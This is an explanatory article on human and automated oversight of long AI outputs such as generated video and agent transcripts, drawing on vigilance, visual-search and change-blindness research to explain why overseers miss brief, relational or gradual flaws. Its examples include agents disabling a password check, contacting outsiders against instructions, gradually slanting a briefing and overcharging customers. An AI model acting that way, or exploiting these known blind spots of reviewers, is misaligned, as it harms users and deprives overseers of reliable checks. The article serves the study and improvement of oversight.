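# Human oversight of outputs whose flaws are spread across time

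## What it means for a flaw to be spread across time

Human oversight of AI systems consists largely of checking their outputs. A person can take in a short answer or a single image all at once, but other outputs unfold over time. A generated video plays for seconds or minutes, and an AI agent, which pursues a goal by taking one action after another, may leave a record of hundreds of actions. A flaw in such an output may last a fraction of a second or fill a single line of the record, and some flaws lie only in how one moment relates to another.

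An overseer is whoever checks the output. This may be a human rater or reviewer, or an automated judge, which is an AI model prompted or trained to assess another system's output.

### Generated video and agent transcripts

Video generators usually work from a written description, sometimes with a starting image. Their clips used to be very short. Kang, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *GeneVA*, gathered 16,356 videos from three generators, and these average just over three seconds. Newer models make longer clips. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, announced a Google model that makes 15 seconds at a time. According to 杨, in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*, a Chinese-language news report from September 2026, Kling 4.0, from a subsidiary of the Chinese company Kuaishou, makes up to 30 seconds, and users can extend a clip to two minutes. At 24 frames per second, a common rate, 30 seconds of video is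 720 still images.

A transcript, also called a trajectory, trace or log, is the record of an agent's run. According to the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, it typically contains the task instruction, the agent's own comments, its tool calls (such as requests to run a command or search the web) and whatever the tools returned. Transcripts vary widely in length. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), runs on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, average 28 steps, and the longest runs in that collection reach 200. The web-search agents in *SearchAuditor* (2026) produced transcripts averaging about 65,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That is very roughly 50,000 words, the length of a short novel, and three quarters of it is text that tools returned.

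Some runs are far longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examined one in which an agent worked on a machine-learning research paper. The agent made 554 tool calls and handed work to 79 sub-agents, and together they generated 13 million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours to read them. Some large token counts mean less reading, though. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, the median run for one pairing of model and software used 21.9 million tokens, but models wrote only about 0.5% of all the tokens in the benchmark's runs. Most of the rest was earlier material that the software resent to the model with every call.

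People check these outputs for several reasons, and the consequences of missing a flaw depend on the reason. One reason is to compare models. Artificial Analysis shows screened evaluators two unlabelled clips made from the same prompt and ranks the models by their choices (*Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*). Arena (2026), which also ranks models by votes, listed 420,893 votes on 39 video models by May 2026. Evaluations of agents more often grade the final result automatically as a pass or fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that this is not enough evidence, partly because an agent can reach a sound final answer through flawed steps. Public institutes have begun to review transcripts as well. If overseers miss flaws in these evaluations, the ranking or capability estimate will be wrong.

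Developers also use human judgements to train video generators. For *Reward Lightning* (2026), five professional annotators rated videos to build a set of 64,390 pairs, each labelled with a preferred video or a tie. Developers use such data to train a reward model, a program that predicts which output people would prefer, and then adjust the generator to score well on it. In *GenRM-Flow*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) point out that any error in the scoring carries over directly into the trained generator. If raters routinely overlook flicker, training gives the generator no push to reduce it.

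Some agents already work for customers. Pilditch and colleagues list several commercial platforms, including LangSmith and Langfuse, that companies use to inspect transcripts and monitor applications. The flaws that matter most to these companies can be single expensive actions. For example, Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

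### Buried, relational and cumulative flaws

Flaws differ in how much of an output someone has to consider together to see that something is wrong. One moment is enough for some flaws, but others take two or three moments or a long stretch.

A **buried flaw** is visible at one moment in a long output that is otherwise sound. For example, in a ten-second clip of a woman pouring tea, her hand might have six fingers for five frames near the end, about a fifth of a second. Anyone who paused the clip there would see it. Similarly, an agent updating a company's website might take 200 steps, all of them fine except step 143, where it runs a command that switches off the password check on the administrators' page. A competent reviewer who opened that step would object at once.

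A **relational flaw** is a mismatch between moments that each look right alone. For example, in a video, a man sets a red mug on a table, the camera turns to the window and back, and the mug is blue. No single frame is wrong, since the mug could be either colour. In a transcript, the user might tell the agent at step 12 to contact nobody outside the company, and at step 160 the agent sends a supplier a polite and accurate email. A reviewer who read only step 160 would find nothing wrong. The moments can also be adjacent, as when a wall flickers between two shades from frame to frame. *ArtiFix* (2026), which presents a method for repairing generated video, had observers watch moving clips because many defects become visible only in motion.

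A **cumulative flaw** consists of many small deviations, none of which would matter by itself. In a 30-second video, a speaker's face might change slightly each second until a different person is finishing the speech. An agent asked to write a neutral briefing on a planned bridge might revise its draft twenty times, dropping one small reservation each time, until the briefing reads as a case for building the bridge. Pointless repetition is also a cumulative flaw. Calling a tool twice is unremarkable, but one agent in *SWE-Marathon* made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Long repetitions of this kind did not trigger the benchmark's final check.

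The boundaries between these kinds are soft. Putting the first and last frames of the speech side by side turns the drifting face into a relational flaw that is easy to spot. Presenting an output differently can therefore make a flaw easier to see without changing the output.

Researchers who study video often divide defects differently. Kang and colleagues separate spatial artifacts, such as distorted shapes, from temporal ones. Temporal artifacts are defects in how the video changes over time, such as flicker, vanishing objects or physically impossible motion. The six-fingered hand is a spatial artifact by this division, since a still image shows it. A viewer may still miss it because it is on screen for only a fifth of a second.

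### Four points at which an overseer can fail

The overseer may never look at the flawed part. Artificial Analysis lets its evaluators vote once each video has played for eight seconds, but the standard clip lasts ten, so they can vote without seeing the end. Reviewers of transcripts skip far more. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide, calls it impractical to read every transcript in a large dataset. It recommends reading some in full, sampling, and looking at only the start and end of others. This is sensible advice, but a reader who looks only at the start and end will miss a flaw in the middle, such as one at step 143. Automated judges can also miss the flawed part, for instance when the software around them passes along only one of the 24 frames in each second of video.

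An overseer can also look at a flaw without noticing it. A viewer who is watching the tea can miss the six-fingered hand when it appears. *DAVID-XR1* (2025), which trains a model to explain why a video looks generated, has annotators mark the time of every defect because defects are often brief. *ArtiFix* asked observers to judge repairs, and coloured the repaired region red so that they wouldn't first have to find the artifact in a few seconds of looping video.

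A reviewer can also miss a relational flaw by **noticing the parts without connecting them**. The reviewer may understand both the instruction at step 12 and the email at step 160, but fail to connect them because they read the instruction an hour earlier. Pilditch and colleagues describe the need to interpret distant events together as one reason transcript review is slow and depends on scarce experts.

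Lastly, an overseer may **see the flaw without letting it change the verdict**. Sometimes the overseer reasonably judges that the flaw is minor. The arithmetic that turns ratings into a verdict can also have this effect. *Reward Lightning* has annotators score each video from 1 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on how well it matches the prompt, its motion and its visual quality. The first two scores count double, and the video with the higher total wins. A clip with poor motion that is otherwise excellent gets 6 + 2 + 3 = 11, while a clip that is acceptable on all three gets 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. The clip with poor motion wins, although the annotators saw the problem and gave it the lowest mark.

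Nobody can tell from the verdict alone which of these failures occurred, since the flawed output passes in every case. But the right fix depends on the failure. Slower playback may help a viewer notice the sixth finger, but it won't help a rater who saw the hand and gave the clip full marks anyway.

### Measuring what an overseer catches

Suppose an overseer checks 100 outputs, 10 of which are flawed. The overseer flags 12, and 6 of those flags are correct.

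| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 6 correct flags plus 84 correct passes out of 100, or 90%. *Recall* is the share of flawed outputs that the overseer flags, 6 of 10, or 60%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, 6 of 12, or 50%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that the overseer flags, 6 of 90, or about 7%.

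Accuracy is high because most of the outputs are sound, and approving a sound output counts as a success. An overseer who approved all 100 without looking at them would also be 90% accurate, with a recall of zero, so when flaws are rare, high accuracy is almost no evidence that anyone is catching them.

Precision also depends on how rare flaws are. If recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same but only 10 outputs in 1,000 are flawed, the overseer raises 6 correct flags and 66 false ones, and precision drops to 8%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much trouble each false alarm causes. Kirgis and colleagues consider a coding agent that might delete a database. Deletions are rare and a person can check a suspected one quickly, so they advise designing the search to miss as few as possible.

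Recall also depends on whether it is counted by clip or by flaw. If a clip has three flaws and the overseer spots one, recall is 100% by clip and 33% by flaw. Computing recall requires knowing which flaws the overseer missed, and lists of known flaws are often incomplete. Kang and colleagues, for example, let annotators mark at most five artifacts per video because they wanted the ones a typical viewer would notice.

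A flag can also be right by luck. A reviewer might reject the bridge briefing over a spelling mistake and never see the slant. *Localization*, or saying where in the output the flaw is, guards against this. For video, *Verus-Insight* (2026) defines it as giving the time interval and the region of the picture that a described artifact occupies. A common way to score an interval is to divide the overlap between the overseer's answer and the reference answer by the total time the two cover. If the flaw runs from second 4 to second 6 and the overseer marks seconds 5 to 7, the overlap is one second out of three, so the score is 0.33.

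Localizing a flaw in a transcript means naming a step or a span, a contiguous part of the transcript that reviewers treat as one unit. Reviewers often look for the decisive step, usually the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the run from failing. This step can be far from any visible problem, because an early error compounds through the later steps that depend on it.

All of these measures need a reference answer. When there is none, researchers often ask several people to judge the same items and report how far they agree. Raw agreement misleads for the same reason that accuracy does. If two raters each flag 10 outputs in 100 at random, they will agree on about 82 of them, nearly all by both passing the same output. *Chance-corrected agreement*, usually a statistic called kappa, allows for this:

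κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two raters agree on 90 outputs, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This version for two raters is called Cohen's kappa. *Reward Lightning* reports Fleiss' kappa, which handles larger groups, for a sample of 1,000 video pairs.

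Raters can agree and still be wrong. If two people both stop watching a clip after eight seconds, they can agree that it has no flaws and both miss one in the ninth. Pilditch and colleagues make the same point about automated judges, whose agreement is some evidence that a label is reliable. Showing that the label is correct requires comparing it with the truth, which in practice usually means a human expert's validated judgement.

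## Why human attention fails over a long sequence

Psychologists studied how people miss things in long sequences decades before there was any AI output to check. Their participants watched radar-like displays, searched medical images and luggage scans, and viewed films. Software engineering researchers later ran similar experiments on people reviewing code. None of these experiments used generated video or agent transcripts, so applying their results to overseers is an inference, and it is safer the more closely the experimental task resembles rating AI output.

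### Time on task

In 1943 Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, began to investigate why radar operators in the Royal Air Force were missing German submarines. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe his test in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Observers watched a line like a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report an occasional double step. Detection fell steeply over the first 30 minutes and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call this fall the *vigilance decrement*.

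A double step resembles a buried flaw, since it is over in a moment and everything around it is normal. The observers were watching the hand, so the obvious explanation is that they looked without noticing. But people may also report less because they have become more reluctant to report. Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities by using the false-alarm rate as well as recall:

sensitivity: d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

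criterion: c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means someone is better at telling flawed items from sound ones. A higher c means they want more evidence before they flag anything. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of flawed clips and 20% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. If c rises to 0.8 while d′ stays the same, the reviewer flags only 52% of the flawed clips and 5% of the sound ones, despite being just as able to tell them apart.

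Recent studies reviewed by Hemmerich and colleagues attribute much of the decline in detection over time to people needing stronger evidence before they report a target, and to occasional lapses of attention. There is less consistent evidence that people become worse at telling targets from non-targets. If raters of AI video behave the same way, a tired rater will sometimes see a sixth finger and decide it isn't worth reporting.

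Psychologists disagree about whether vigilance tasks demand too much or too little. According to overload theories, constantly distinguishing signals from non-signals uses up mental resources, and in some experiments performance does decline more steeply on harder tasks. According to underload theories, monotony lets the mind drift, and in other experiments people do better when the task is more varied. One study found that performance declined on easy and hard tasks but not on moderately demanding ones, although later studies haven't always replicated this. Someone managing raters would simplify the work based on the first theory but make it more varied based on the second. Rest breaks are a safer choice because they restore at least part of the lost performance.

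The psychologist P. A. Hancock has argued that the decline in attention over time is largely a product of laboratory studies, in which experimenters assign a dull watch to people who did not choose it. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines appear in automated driving and military surveillance. They also report a mammography study in which readers' sensitivity did not decline, and evidence that people do better when they control the pace.

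Rating is more like reading mammograms than watching Mackworth's clock, because raters can often decide when to start the next clip, and someone reading a saved transcript can stop and go back. A 30-second video is also far too short to show a 30-minute decline, so any decline would appear between the first and last clips of a session. A person who supervises an agent live, waiting for a rare bad action, is much more like a radar operator. Even then, Mackworth's curve is not a sound basis for setting a safe shift length, because it is a group average that individuals seldom follow.

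### When flaws are rare

Vigilance experiments mix the effects of time on task and target rarity. Visual search experiments can isolate the effect of rarity by changing how often the target appears. In a 2005 study of this kind by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed the target 7% of the time when it was present in half of the images and 30% of the time when it was present in 1% of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this increase in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

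Experts also miss rare targets. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* summarises a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which mammographers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers when cancer was much less rare. The rarity of each kind of target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A video rater who sees plenty of distorted hands may therefore still be poor at spotting a kind of artifact that turns up once in a thousand clips.

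Most of these experiments used still images, but targets are harder to find in moving ones. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024), people found 51.6% of targets in static displays and 40.2% in moving ones. They found 37.3% of rare targets in moving displays.

In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) analysed an experiment in which drivers watched third-of-a-second clips of real dashboard-camera footage and said whether each showed a hazard that called for immediate action. Hazards appeared in 50% of clips in one session and 4% in another. When drivers got feedback on their answers after each clip, they missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often in the 4% session. The effect was smaller without feedback. These clips resemble AI video more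 than letters on a screen do, but they were much shorter than a typical generated clip, and the drivers could not replay them.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they were right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was usually nothing to find. People rating AI output rarely get a correct answer after each item, so these laboratory figures may overstate the problem for them. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results, so the average itself may be too high.

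A stricter criterion may not be the whole explanation, though. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls 1,420 times, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate, especially when targets were rare. In most statistical comparisons, mind wandering accounted for nearly all of the low-prevalence effect. However, the experimenters did not control whose mind wandered, and several competing models fitted almost equally well. They concluded that rarity probably has some direct effect too.

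Mind wandering made people worse both when a target was present and when it was absent. This looks like a loss of sensitivity, which does not fit neatly with the pooled result from Caruso and colleagues, who found no such loss on average. If the criterion is the main problem, telling raters to flag anything doubtful should help, though it would also produce more false alarms. That instruction would do little for a rater whose mind is wandering.

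Eye-tracking studies that Dewis and colleagues review show two further ways the low-prevalence effect can make people miss flaws. People often never look directly at a rare target, and when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it as something harmless. Both findings apply most directly to buried flaws, since all the targets in these studies were visible at a single moment.

Researchers have tried many remedies, and most have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several:

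- showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at
- recording them on video, which improved detection overall but left the effect in place
- showing half of the image at a time
- making them wait before they could answer
- having two people search, which reduced the effect in one study but not in another

Becker and colleagues had more success with probes, extra trials in which a target was always present and the computer revealed it afterwards. They had students search 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 probes raised detection on the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. But when students had to search for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the probes contained it. If this carries over to video, planting clips with malformed hands would make raters better at spotting malformed hands but would do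 little to help them spot flicker. Probes may also increase false alarms, as happened when Wolfe and colleagues tried bursts of frequent targets with feedback, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017).

Changing the question has also worked, up to a point. Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, even if no target was present, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. When Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second question, whether the chosen item really was the target, the effect came back. A similar approach for transcripts would ask reviewers to pick the most suspicious step in every run. They might then pick the command that switches off the password check, but they could still talk themselves into approving it.

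### Changes across cuts and interruptions

People can recognize the target in a search experiment by looking at it alone. A relational flaw shows up only when outputs are compared, so missing one is more like change blindness, the failure to notice that something has changed between two views.

Levin and Simons (1997), in *Failure to detect changes to attended objects in motion pictures*, used short films to test whether viewers notice changes between shots. In one film, two women talk at a table. Between one shot and the next, one woman's scarf disappears, the other woman's arms move and their plates change. Earlier experiments had changed arbitrary objects that viewers may not have been attending to. Levin and Simons showed that people can miss changes even to the things they are watching.

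*The hazards of perception* (2019) describes an experiment in which an experimenter started a conversation with a pedestrian. Workmen then carried a door between them, and a different person took the experimenter's place behind it. Only half of the pedestrians noticed the change.

People can miss a change to an object even when they have taken in the object itself. In *The relationship between change detection and recognition of centrally attended objects*, viewers who had missed a change in a film could still recognise the object better than chance in almost all conditions. They had kept some information about it but had not used it to detect the change. This closely resembles noticing the parts without connecting them, and the task is almost the same as the example of the red mug that turns blue while the camera is on the window.

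Other misses happen simply because the person never looked at what changed. Levin, Seiffert and colleagues (2018), in *Are failures to look, to represent, or to learn*, point out that this may be why someone misses a changed icon in a software tutorial.

Change blindness is more relevant to some temporal artifacts than to others. A sudden change normally creates visible motion, which draws the eye. People miss the change when a cut, a blink or an object passing in front hides that motion. Nothing hides it when a wall flickers in a continuous shot, so change blindness experiments provide little evidence about whether viewers would miss the flicker. The experiments are much more relevant to objects that change while off screen. Very slow changes also produce little motion, which may help explain why a viewer could miss a face gradually turning into someone else's.

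These failures may be less worrying for someone who employs trained raters. The people in the street had no reason to check whether they were still talking to the same person. *Demystifying visual awareness* (2020) makes a similar point about the films. A viewer who does not expect errors is trying to follow the scene, which does not require keeping track of a scarf. People find changes much faster when they know where to look or what kind of change to look for, so telling raters to check that objects keep their colour and shape should help, although a rater told to check twenty such things would face a different problem.

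The comparison is looser for transcripts, because the instruction at step 12 and the email at step 160 are pieces of text. Code review offers closer evidence. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Baum and colleagues on *delocalized defects*, which a reviewer can find only by combining information from different places in the code. Reviewers with greater working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task, found more of these defects, but working memory was only weakly related to finding other kinds.

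A variation on Mackworth's clock test also showed that people can notice events without seeing how they are related. In *Quantifying the Transition from Unconscious to Conscious Detection of Temporal Patterns* (2024), 44 people detected an average of 78% of the clock's odd movements. Some of these movements followed a pattern, which only 18 people (41%) identified correctly. Someone reviewing the bridge briefing might similarly notice several deleted reservations without realising that every deletion favoured the bridge.

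### After the first flaw

When an output contains more than one flaw, finding the first may make the next harder to find. Radiologists have studied this problem for over 50 years under the name *satisfaction of search*. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) defines it as becoming less likely to detect a later target after finding an earlier one in the same image. The effect also occurs in laboratory searches for simple letters.

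The name *satisfaction of search* comes from an early explanation, that a radiologist who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking. A newer name, *subsequent search misses*, leaves the cause open. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016), work by Berbaum and colleagues showed that the early explanation was wrong. A newer experiment, *Satisfaction of search* (2026), has revived it. In a task modelled on medical image reading, people who missed a second target tended to have ended their search early. This is an association, so stopping early may not have caused the misses.

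The two explanations describe different failures of oversight. A reviewer who stops reading at the first error never sees the rest of the transcript, and requiring a complete read would fix that. A reviewer who keeps reading but less carefully looks at the second error without noticing it.

Stopping early is often reasonable when the overseer only has to decide whether a run passes or fails, because one serious error settles it. It becomes a problem when the overseer has to list every flaw or judge how bad the run was. For example, a reviewer who finds a broken link at step 40, marks the run as having a minor fault and skims the rest could overlook a missing password check at step 143. Medical images and letter displays show everything at once, so these studies don't show whether the effect is stronger or weaker when the second flaw comes minutes later.

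### Position in a long review

Code review is the closest of these tasks to reading a transcript. Before a change becomes part of a program, another programmer reads it and comments on any problems. The website GitHub calls a proposed change a pull request and lists its files in alphabetical order.

Fregnan and colleagues first examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 projects and found that files shown later received fewer comments. This held after they accounted for the size of the changes, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. But later files might have had fewer problems, so they also ran an experiment.

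In the experiment, 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change spread across five short files. Two of the files had one bug each. One bug gave customers at membership level 2 no discount, although the comment above the code specified 10%. The other was a missing "break" command, which made the program apply two shipping charges to orders from the UK. For about half of the participants, the discount bug was in the first file and the shipping bug in the last. For the others, these two files were swapped.

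| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount bug was statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues describe it as 64% lower odds of detection, which exaggerates the change if read as a probability. The detection rate fell by about two fifths. The difference for the shipping bug was smaller and could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that position matters for every kind of flaw.

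Both bugs were buried flaws, each visible within one file. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, so some of the misses may have happened because participants spent less time looking. We can't tell from time on screen whether they also read the last file less carefully. When Fregnan and colleagues asked them afterwards, about three quarters said that a file's position had not affected whether they found the bugs. Asking raters whether they were still paying attention at the end is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

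The same data allow a small test of satisfaction of search. If finding one bug had no bearing on finding the other, about 25 people would have found both, and 26 did, so there was no sign of the effect. This may be because a second bug in a different file is unlike a second tumour in the same image, or because the effect was too small to detect with 106 people.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 real pull requests to see whether reviewers miss more bugs in files that appear later. It counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change that file also fixed a bug in it. The share of files with a missed bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. But the correlation between position and missed bugs was only 0.02, and the measure is crude, since it labels more than half of all files as buggy. The study therefore gives little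 reason to think that order has a large effect on software quality. The result for the number of files was clearer. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%.

The five files in the experiment had 44 to 63 lines each, so position affected detection in a text of roughly 250 lines. Agent transcripts can be hundreds of times longer. Fregnan and colleagues thought that longer reviews might show a stronger effect, but they did not test this because they expected more participants to give up. A code review tool can help by putting the riskiest files first, but this works badly for transcripts because later steps often make no sense without the earlier ones.

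### Inattention in paid online work

Many of these studies had to remove participants who were not doing the task properly. Dewis and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, a website where people do studies for pay. Their task, like rating clips, was a long series of quick judgements. They accepted only people whose previous work had an approval rate of at least 95%, but still removed 11 of the 71 they recruited. Seven had taken more than a minute over a single display, and four had repeatedly answered in under a quarter of a second, which is too fast to search 16 letters.

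Fregnan and colleagues used the results of 106 of the 372 people who opened their experiment. They dropped everyone who did not finish, as well as anyone who both left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. These exclusions are sensible, but they mean the published detection rates describe the more attentive participants. Detection rates should be lower in an annotation project that keeps everyone's ratings.

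Time limits like these catch people who rush, but they miss a rater who lets the whole clip play while looking at a phone. Another kind of attention check mixes items with known answers into the real work. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which Becker and colleagues describe. The system adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener caught it, and afterwards identifies the image as a test. Screeners who fall below a set standard over a month must take further training.

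The difficulty of the planted item determines what such a check can show. A clip of static would expose a rater who isn't watching at all, but not one who watches every clip and misses flaws that last a fifth of a second, so a project that needs raters to catch brief artifacts has to plant some. Planted items could also measure fatigue. Becker and colleagues suggest that if they are spread through the work, an employer could see when a person starts missing more of them and needs a break.

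## How people rate video that goes wrong part of the time

A rater who notices a flaw still has to decide how much to count it. If a clip looks right for nine seconds and wrong for one, the rater could give it a high score because most of it is fine, or a low score because of its worst moment. Psychologists have used emotional films and painful medical procedures to study how people turn a changing experience into a single judgement. Television engineers have run similar tests with faulty pictures. Less evidence of this kind exists for AI-generated video, although annotators have marked the flaws in thousands of generated clips.

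### The worst moment, the ending and the length

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) proposed that people judge a past experience by averaging a few moments they remember. The length of the experience then has little effect of its own, which they called *duration neglect*. If people added up all the moments instead, an unpleasant film that lasted twice as long should seem about twice as bad.

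To test this, they showed 32 students pleasant films, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and aversive ones, such as a medical film of an amputation. Each of the 12 test films had a long version and a short version made from about the first third of the long one, and each student saw only one version of each film. The films had no plot, so the long versions mostly added more of the same kind of footage. Students moved a knob while watching to show how good or bad they felt. After each film, they marked on a 100-millimetre line how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

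The long pleasant films scored 53 on average and the short ones 50, a difference that could easily be chance. The long aversive films scored 65 and the short ones 55. That difference was reliable, but students also felt worse and worse as these films went on. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman accounted for the most intense moment and the last ten seconds, length was almost unrelated to the overall scores. The students had noticed the difference in length, since they estimated the long versions were about twice as long as the short ones.

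According to the *peak-end rule*, an overall judgement of an experience is roughly the average of its most intense moment (the peak) and its final one. In an earlier experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, people read reports of someone else's discomfort, which that person had supposedly rated from 0 to 10 every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The first series adds five minutes of discomfort to the second, but its peak and end average 6 instead of 8.

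The peak-end rule also applies to real pain. Shadmehr (2013) describes a study in which Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) asked 154 patients having a colonoscopy, and 133 having lithotripsy to break up hardened masses, to rate their pain every minute. The total pain patients later reported correlated strongly with their worst pain and with their pain in the last three minutes. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled studies of this kind and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration or of how the experience began.

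The peak and the end don't always matter equally. For the aversive films, the worst moment predicted the overall scores well, and the ending added almost nothing to the prediction. Peak and end effects can also depend on whether people answer a global question or a more specific one, as Back (2025) found in a study of well-being. It may therefore help to ask video raters about particular things, such as whether objects kept their shape, although a study of well-being is only weak evidence for that.

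### Brief faults in television pictures

Digital television made this a practical problem for engineers, because compression produces faults that come and go with the content of the scene. Aldridge and colleagues (1995) showed viewers compressed sequences lasting 10 or 30 seconds. In the 30-second sequences, a fault in the last ten seconds typically lowered the rating by about half a point more, on a five-point scale, than the same fault in the first ten. Researchers call this extra weight on the most recent material a *recency effect*.

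In *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality*, Hands and Avons (2001) ran five experiments on how the position, length and severity of a fault affect the rating. They found the same recency effect in 30-second sequences. The length of a fault made little difference, and the best predictor of the rating was how bad the picture got at its worst. So duration neglect and the importance of the peak appeared in judgements of picture quality, which are quite different from reports of one's own pain.

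If people rate generated video the same way, a severe flaw can lower the score a lot even if it is brief, provided the rater notices it. This helps catch buried flaws. But a developer can't tell from the score whether a hand was malformed for half a second or for the whole clip. A clip that flickers faintly throughout may also score only slightly lower than one that flickers faintly for a moment, even though it is clearly worse.

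Recency probably matters less for very short clips, such as those of three to five seconds. The International Telecommunication Union's standard *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023) reports that memory effects were not significant when viewers compared 10-second excerpts with an undistorted original. The 30-second clips that newer generators produce are as long as the sequences in which both television studies found a recency effect, so a good ending could partly make up for an early flaw.

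Compression faults make the picture look worse while they last, but many flaws in generated video do not. A relational flaw, such as the red mug that turns blue, leaves every frame looking sharp. None of these television experiments shows how much such a flaw would lower a rating, or whether its position in the video would matter.

### Rating while watching

Viewers can also rate a video while it plays, which engineers call continuous rating. In ITU's single-stimulus version, they watch the video once, without seeing the undistorted original, and move a slider along a 10-centimetre track as the quality changes. A computer records the slider's position twice a second. The standard calls for at least 15 non-expert viewers, programme segments of at least five minutes, and sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. Averaging the positions across viewers gives a curve of quality over time.

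Continuous rating produces a curve that shows roughly when the quality dropped, which a single score can't do. It also relies less on memory. When Hands and Avons had people rate continuously, the recency effect disappeared.

One drawback is that people take time to react. In *Instantaneous and Overall Judgements for Time-Varying Speech Quality* (2001), listeners took about 10 seconds to adjust their ratings after a large, sudden drop in the quality of recorded speech, and about 30 seconds after an improvement. Film viewers seem to be quicker, since Fredrickson and Kahneman report that people using their knob registered large changes within seconds. But even a two-second lag is a problem in a five-second clip, because viewers might not move the slider in response to a flaw near the end before the clip is over. The ITU also warns that the lag varies between viewers, which can affect the average.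 A brief dip will be wider and shallower on the averaged curve than on any one viewer's curve.

Using a slider also takes some attention away from the video. Fredrickson and Kahneman put a row of coloured lights above the screen so that students could see their current rating without looking down at the knob. They ran a second experiment with 96 students who had no knob. Half of these students knew in advance that they would have to rank the films, and their average rankings closely matched the first group's average scores, with correlations of 0.81 for pleasant films and 0.86 for aversive ones. Working the knob seems to have had little effect on people's overall judgements. But it could still make them miss a sixth finger that appears for five frames, which is much harder to notice than an amputation.

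Most uses of ratings require a single number, and there are many ways to get one from a curve. Suppose a 30-second clip has a quality of 100 except for three seconds at 40. The table gives the clip's overall score under four rules.

| Rule | Flaw in first 3 seconds | Flaw in last 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 94 | 94 |
| Average that gives recent moments more weight | 99 | 84 |
| Average that gives bad moments more weight | 72 | 72 |
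| Worst moment only | 40 | 40 |

For the second row, each moment has a weight of e^(−s/10), where s is the number of seconds between that moment and the end of the clip. For the third row, each moment's shortfall from 100 is cubed before averaging, and the cube root of that average is subtracted from 100.

In *Time-varying Image Quality*, Hamberg and de Ridder had people rate a three-minute video continuously and also give overall ratings to segments of 10, 30, 60 and 180 seconds. Their model predicts the overall ratings from the continuous ones. It gives recent moments more weight, with the weight decaying exponentially for earlier moments, and uses a nonlinear average that can give bad moments disproportionate weight. ITU mentions a similar exponential weight but describes the conversion to a single score as still under study.

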